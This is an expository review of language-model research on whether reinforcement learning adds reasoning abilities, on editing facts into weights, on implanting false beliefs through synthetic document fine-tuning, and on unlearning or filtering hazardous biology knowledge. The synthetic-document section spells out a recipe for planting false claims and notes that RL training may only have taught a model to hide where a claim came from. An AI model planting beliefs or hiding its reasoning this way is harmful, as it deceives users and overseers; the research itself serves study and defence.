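Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, and training can raise this average for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lowers it to 0.01 per cent on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, while average pass@64 falls from 96 to about 50 per cent.

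### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained versions did better on all six mathematics benchmarks when given a single try. The base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of tries, then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The same thing happened in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

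In one reinforcement learning run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The fall was partly due to the model's answers becoming less varied. Sampling more randomly restored the variety, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large k.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

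Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds the reasoning abilities of current models trained with reinforcement learning. Their evidence is strong for the models and benchmarks they tested, but showing a general limit would take more evidence. They argue in part that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. They also left open whether much more training would eventually give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks.

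These results don't support a limit on all post-training. When developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, the fine-tuned model beat the base model at every k tested.

According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, say its successes were on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models are weak. The two sides therefore used different tasks as well as different lengths of training, and either difference could explain why they disagree.

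### What changes in the answers

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Most didn't need many attempts, since the base model was right on 23.5 per cent of single samples and its pass@4 was 60 per cent.

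They also tracked the internal features of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during a short training run. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Adding these features to the starting model's activations raised the share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, close to the 17.5 per cent that reinforcement learning achieved. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The short run seems mostly to have taught the model to put its answer where the checker would find it. (Formatting also accounted for much of the gain from RandOpt, the random-search method that rivalled GRPO.)

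Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8 per cent, up from 30.0 per cent for the starting model.

Du and colleagues also compared training with putting worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, examples raised a base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost the 76.0 per cent that the trained model reached without them. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the score from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4 per cent.

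In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which of the trained model's choices matter on hard problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The team let the base model write answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, made at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each still contained around 250 substitutions.

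Some of these choices are easy to imitate. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin this way recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Other simple substitutes failed:

| Method | Accuracy on a single try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
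| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word at fixed points did more harm than good. In a sample of newly successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so a few phrases of self-correction don't fully explain the gain.

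At k = 256, the base and trained models scored about the same, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, which agrees with Yue's results. The mixture of the two scored 67.5 per cent, which was significantly higher statistically than the trained model's score but not the base model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say these results do not show that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

Still, a base model can be very unlikely to reach an answer even when each choice leading to it is ordinary. If a solution needs 20 particular choices and the model makes each one half the time, it will make all 20 about once in a million attempts.

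### When known steps combine into something new

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) base their account of reinforcement learning on the same arithmetic. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If the accuracy of each step rises to 70 per cent, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, which is about 70 times as high.

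Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by using invented symbol systems. In one, the model had to add letters by their position in the alphabet, counting A as zero and starting again at A after Z, so that A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could solve 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight afterwards. The average success rate on these was 60 per cent.

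No chain ever earned a reward, so this improvement cannot have come from reinforcing chains the model happened to solve. The product of the single-step accuracies also predicted accuracy on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But the training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

Wang and colleagues treat a model as lacking an ability if it fails all 128 attempts at a problem, so their conclusion depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts 27 per cent of the time, and in 1,024 attempts 92 per cent of the time. The same ability could therefore count as new in one study and old in another. Their base models had also been through ordinary pretraining, which almost certainly included the underlying arithmetic in other forms.

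Zhang, Neubig and Yue also controlled pretraining, by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO and counted an answer as right only if every step was right. When they applied GRPO to problems of the same length, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't change, which matches Yang Yue's finding of no new abilities. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared if the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

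In a second experiment, the models saw long problems in one setting during pretraining, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When problems in the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed in that setting, even though half of its training problems used it. When they made up 1 per cent, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations.

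Next-token training can supply some of what is missing. With the same total compute, a model given both midtraining on 11-to-14-operation problems and reinforcement learning scored 10.8 percentage points higher on the hardest problems than a model given only reinforcement learning.

Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a grammar of 20 symbols, which let them check every step their model took. In this grammar, for example, the string "ae" can shrink to "c" and "bc" can shrink to "a". They trained a small transformer from scratch to apply one rule at a time, in either direction. During reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward for the right final symbol even if some steps broke the rules. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit.

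The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from both groups within 16 attempts. It did this by merging steps, for instance by shortening "bae" directly to "a", although the pretraining data contained no merged steps. Merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and began to outnumber single-rule steps at around 12,500, which fits the argument for prolonged training.

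The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful answers. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also taught the model invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. GRPO makes a step less probable if it is more common in failures than in successes on the same problem, so it filtered out more of these errors.

The order of the pretraining data also mattered. Shrinking steps were about equally common in two base models' data, but in one model's data more of them came in succession. That model later developed many more merged steps.

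The token limit partly caused this result. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the harder problems one rule at a time, so part of the trained model's gain was the ability to work more briefly. But the base model solved only 10 of the 16 easiest problems, which did fit within the limit, so length was not the only obstacle.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one gate at a time, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely succeeded even with 1,024. The trained model also learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in a single step. It had seen no examples of this step and no training problem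 had required it, yet it applied the step correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce something new by combining steps that a model already knows but would almost never complete in sequence unaided. This also requires training problems easy enough for the model to earn some rewards. Pretraining supplied the parts of the solution, but the solution is new in the practical sense that a user could not have obtained it from the base model with any reasonable number of samples.

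### Agents that search for information

Agents, which are models that act in several rounds and see the results, may have more opportunity to combine steps. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer such questions. They counted how many of 100 test questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

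| Model | Two-step search questions solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 |
| After imitating expert searches | 73 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the starting model had not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. On a single try, the starting model was slightly ahead, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5 per cent, so the trained model's advantage appeared only with more attempts. This is the opposite of Yue's pattern, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

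The evidence for expansion is weak. If each of the six changed questions had been equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three and lost three, so a few changes in each direction are normal.

The contrast with imitation is more convincing. Both methods used the same 200 training questions, but the reinforcement-learning model solved nine test questions that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model missed. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used an average of about 40 different search sequences, the reinforcement-learning model about 45, and the imitation model about 15. Training on 200 expert examples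 narrowed the range of problems the agent could solve, whereas learning from a stronger source had widened that range for Yue's mathematics model.

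## Rewriting what a model treats as true

Changing one fact seems like a smaller task than teaching a skill. To make a model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", only one word of its output has to change. Researchers have mainly tried either calculating a small change to the weights or training the model on text in which the new claim is true. Both methods can change the answer, but they differ a great deal in what else they change.

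### A layer as a key–value store

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves such facts. They ran the model normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which often made its answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal activation from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

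The last matrix in such a block, W, turns a vector k into Wk. Meng and colleagues treat it as a store in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v = Wk is a value that carries facts about it. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), writes a new entry:

1. Average the activations for the subject's name over many short contexts, which gives the key k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the block's output, without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
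3. Find the new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution,

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text.

Suppose keys have two coordinates and values have one. Suppose also that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so existing keys mostly use the first coordinate. To raise the value for the key (1, 1) by 1, ROME changes the weights by about (0.01, 0.99). The value for an existing key (1, 0) then changes by only 0.01. A weight change of (0.5, 0.5) would fit the new fact equally well but change the old value by 0.5.

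After a single edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on almost every test prompt and on 96 per cent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit.

### Many edits

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the small disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, therefore restrict each edit to directions that other facts do not use. They collect the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a matrix P that removes every direction in which those keys vary. Any change of the form ΔP then satisfies

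(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer's output for those facts stays the same. In the small example, if existing keys never used the second coordinate, AlphaEdit could put the whole change there and leave the old values exactly as they were. Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little variation as unused, and the protection is approximate.

After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B favoured the new answer over the old one 99 per cent of the time with AlphaEdit and 66 per cent with MEMIT, a version of ROME for editing many facts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the AlphaEdit result, but found that after 5,000 edits the rate fell to about 49 per cent, no better than chance, in all four models tested. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B had also lost most of its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. GPT-J's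 editing score had recovered to 98 per cent by then, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or an evaluation error.

AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 after only 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales each feed-forward block's output before passing it on, which probably breaks the assumption that a change to the matrix simply adds to the result.

### What one edited fact leaves behind

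*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes what else should be true of a model's outputs after an edit adds a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, for the musician Prince. The model should also list Prince as a sibling of Carminowe. It should include Carminowe among the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" and of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because both descriptions refer to Prince. It should still list Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

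A key–value edit guarantees none of this. It stores the change under Prince's key, but a question about Carminowe produces a different key, whose value is unchanged. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a fact and its reverse need two separate edits. An edit can also alter facts it should leave alone, because in a model that reads from left to right, "Prince's siblings are" and "Prince's mother is" produce the same key at the word "Prince". Questions with several steps are also difficult, because the model has to combine the new fact with old ones. In an example from *MQuAKE* (2023), an editor replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as head of the British government, and the model then has to recall who Sunak's wife is to say who is married to the prime minister.

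Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on 5,000 edits and found that they often failed to update other facts that follow from the edited one. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. More recently, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors changed 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed and 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit changed 71 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, because its guarantee covers a fixed sample of other facts and not the neighbours of each edit.

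### How training text makes a fact usable

Ordinary training can also store a fact in a form that the model cannot use to answer later questions. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

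When each person had one biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only about 10 per cent of the new questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered about 97 per cent correctly. The variety changed where the models stored the information. A probe could then read a person's details from the activations at their name, whereas with a single biography the details depended on the words that came before them in the text, which a question does not include. Fine-tuning on questions could not fix this later, but adding varied biographies of some people during pretraining also helped the models answer questions about others who had only one.

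These experiments used small models and invented people, but later work on real language models suggests the same conclusion. For example, Yang rewrote 265 works into a much larger and more varied text, and Llama 3 8B learned facts from it that it did not learn from repeated training on the originals.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning applies this lesson to false claims. (Developers also use it with documents about how AI systems behave, to shape a model's character.) Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following steps:

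1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then full documents that presuppose the claim.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short marker in front of each document and exclude the marker from the loss. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
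5. Fine-tune the model on the mixture by next-token prediction, using LoRA.

The marker and the web pages are there to stop the model from mentioning the claim everywhere. Without them, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug brought the drug up in answers about careers in health policy.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens and 40,000 web pages. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

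| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by Claude. For AlphaEdit, they broke each universe context into single-sentence edits.

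### Measuring belief depth

A model may repeat a claim when asked without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. "Belief" here describes the model's behaviour and internal activity, and does not require it to have beliefs in a human sense.

To test generality, they gave the models tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents and prompted models generally applied the implanted claims in such tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. This may be partly because AlphaEdit is designed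 for a short subject and a short answer, and a detailed story is hard to reduce to that form. Giving it many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

Paraphrases were enough for a model to repeat a claim, but it also needed varied documents to use the claim widely. With the total held at 40,000 documents, generating them from more distinct prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its answers to indirect ones.

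To test robustness, the team told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that agreed with the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it, except for some egregiously false claims.

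More reasoning made little difference to whether the model accepted implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F. The model rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through an answer.

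The fine-tuned models dropped the false claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts than when they were given arguments against the claim. But a search result supporting the false claim also swayed the original model, so the effect partly reflects a general tendency to follow documents in the prompt. All these challenges took place within a conversation, so they do not show whether an implanted claim would survive further training.

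For the third test, the team trained a linear probe on internal representations to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, in both prompted and fine-tuned models. Since prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of a durable change.

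A stricter test used probes trained on examples of implanted falsehoods. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, collected 20 topics that they did not implant, and trained probes on all but one topic at a time. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before then. Detecting a false claim this way does not necessarily show that the model treats it as false, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probes seem to have relied on this.

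### Why plausibility matters

The inverse-cube model was fine-tuned on a claim that conflicts with a great deal of its pretraining data. It used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly called the law false. The fine-tuning seems to have added a second rule that the model uses in some contexts, without removing the first.

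One would expect this from the amount of text for and against each fact. Pretraining text supports the inverse square law through orbits, tides and many worked problems, and 20 million tokens of new documents cannot cover all of them. An obscure golfing decision has few such connections, so the new documents can cover most of the contexts in which it matters.

The original model's probabilities predict how well an implant will work. Slocum and colleagues gave the model a choice between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the log probability of the false one, which explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant plausible claims, while egregious ones kept benefiting from more.

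How reliable the documents appeared mattered surprisingly little. Replacing invented experts with real ones, or removing them, had no clear effect. Even a notice at the top of every document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregious claims. However, training on conversations in which the instructions told the model to pretend did prevent implantation. Without those instructions, the model gave the true answer.

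Across open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, implanted claims held equally well or better as size increased, so scale alone did not make facts learned in pretraining harder to overwrite.

### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Prompted claims were shallow in these experiments, but later training can partly change that. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the system prompt before the document. They computed the loss only on the document. They then put a new false claim in the system prompt and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

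The test measured how often the model acted on the new claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on the claim too, but it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

The number of different claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. With 40 training claims, increasing the documents per claim from 100 to 500 raised the rate on new claims only from 28 to 32 per cent. Similarly, in the regression experiments, a greater variety of tasks led transformers to learn a general method. Here the general method is to treat whatever appears in that part of the prompt as established fact. However, the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and results on other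 datasets were lower.

For most kinds of claim, the trained model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on the specific claim at working out consequences and making estimates. It abandoned the claim more often when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or reasoning. The model then matched the fine-tuned models on some tests, but they acknowledge that the training may only have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt.

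They therefore also looked inside the model, using a method that translates middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false claim. In the trained model, these words were no more common for false claims than for true ones, even before the reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the training changed more than the model's wording, though a model could represent a claim as false in ways this method does not detect.

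### Effects on other knowledge

Teaching a model new facts can make it less accurate about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on short questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned to give the new answers more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

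That experiment used bare questions and answers, which may teach a model to answer whether or not it has the information. Synthetic documents supply much more context, but they have a related side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether things were real or fictional, including famous fictional places such as Hogwarts and newly made-up names such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The model trained on claims in its prompt kept most of this ability. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for any of the models, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

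## Removing knowledge after training and leaving it out beforehand

A fine-tuned model can use a false law of gravity in its calculations and still recognise the law as false, so teaching a new answer does not necessarily delete the old one. Deletion matters when a model knows something its developer doesn't want it to know, such as private information or facts useful for making weapons. The developer can try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or can leave the relevant text out of pretraining. Both methods can produce the same low test score, but they differ mainly in how much further training it takes to raise that score again.

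### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning removes an old ability or only hides it. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some from short programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar to do tasks such as counting how often a letter appears.

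Jain and colleagues took a model that could count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than it had a's, so a model can get all of these right by counting the a's and adding one. This gives the right answer, 3, for a string with two a's and three b's, but it also gives 3 for a string with two a's and five b's. The researchers call a small addition like this to an existing ability a wrapper.

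Several tests suggested that the models had learned wrappers. A linear probe could often still read the number of a's from the activations, and removing 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's counting of a's. Models retrained to count a's recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of b-counting, and within about 3,000 if it had not. A model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. In the compiled models, however, fine-tuning with a larger step size and data without the shortcut did alter the old algorithm, changing which letters the model attended to.

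Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. Some of these models still put a twist in up to 69 per cent of their stories, so they had hardly lost the ability. The fairest comparison is between two fine-tuned models and a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining, because all three started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned models reached 44 and 56 per cent, while the control reached 31. After 300 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 81 and 69 per cent and the control was at 44. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

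### Unlearning in larger models

Many unlearning methods fine-tune a model to do badly on one set of text and well on another. The simplest minimises

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ),

where the two terms are the losses on text to keep and text to forget. The second loss has no upper limit, so training can go on lowering the total by making the model's predictions on the unwanted text ever worse, and this can damage weights that other abilities use. Other methods push the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the unwanted text. One called RMU instead pushes its internal activations there in a random direction.

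*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three language models. The methods tended either to leave much of the knowledge they were meant to remove recoverable or to ruin the model's general performance.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B. They classified each result by whether the loss of knowledge was reversible and whether it spread to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. A single request to forget usually caused a reversible loss that did not spread. With one common unlearning method, Yi-6B's accuracy on the unwanted text fell from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71, and brief retraining brought it back to about 77. The model's internal representations had stayed largely intact.

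After many removal requests in a row, the damage often spread to everything the model knew. Retraining reversed some of these collapses, but not those caused by the harshest settings. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which the removal looked both lasting and targeted, as developers want.

Xu and colleagues also saw some recovery after training on unrelated text, though it was slower. This is better evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights than recovery after retraining on the forgotten text is.

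A model can refuse to discuss a subject it knows about. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined how language models treat political content and concluded that, in the cases studied, post-training mostly changes what a model does with knowledge it retains. For example, a probe could detect political content in a Yi model's activations, but the model did not censor it. The paper presents this conclusion as a description of the behaviour and acknowledges that other internal designs could produce the same results.

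### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain unwanted knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model that never saw the unwanted data. Such a match is a natural goal for unlearning. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

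Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when the team trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the student previously trained on Korean learned it much faster than the other two. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when the unwanted knowledge was multiplication and division.

A network with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose it computes u·v·x, and pretraining set both u and v to 1. Unlearning reduces v to 0 but leaves u at 1, so the output is 0 for every input. A network that never learned the task might have u = 0.01 and v = 0, and it computes exactly the same function. A gradient step changes v in proportion to u, so the output changes in proportion to u². The first step of retraining therefore changes the first network's output 10,000 times as much as the second's, because the first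 network still has a strong feature from pretraining.

Distillation trains a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of an old one (the teacher). It makes unlearning last longer because the student copies what the unlearned model does without inheriting its weights. In the example, training a student with small initial weights to output 0 does not push u to become large. Lee and colleagues confirmed the effect with three ordinary unlearning methods in place of the oracle. The distilled students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The effect was weaker when the unlearning had worked poorly. Distillation might still pass on some traces, since Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's full next-token probabilities can transmit a preference to a student with different starting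 weights.

Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly, by setting

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where N is random noise, β is its scale and α runs from 0 to 1. They then repaired the damaged copy by distillation. A larger α made the removal more durable and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

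The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made Google model. The removal of hazardous knowledge lasted longer, but the model scored about 4.9 per cent lower on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off between lasting removal and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus.

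### Filtering documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of leaving knowledge out. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion of which were a midtraining stage with more scientific and instructional text. They tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for truly dangerous information. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test that scored each answer separately.

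They compared two filters:

| Filter | How it worked | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Removed any document with at least two terms from a list | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Did the same in pretraining, but had a classifier review the listed midtraining documents | 8.42% | 4.96% |

Filtering took less than one per cent of the training computation. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, falling to chance level when each answer was scored separately, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then resisted retraining on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly weakened the protection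 from those later methods.

Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not much in absolute terms. They think collecting suitable expert text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering affected larger models more, but modest retraining on the removed data undid its effects.

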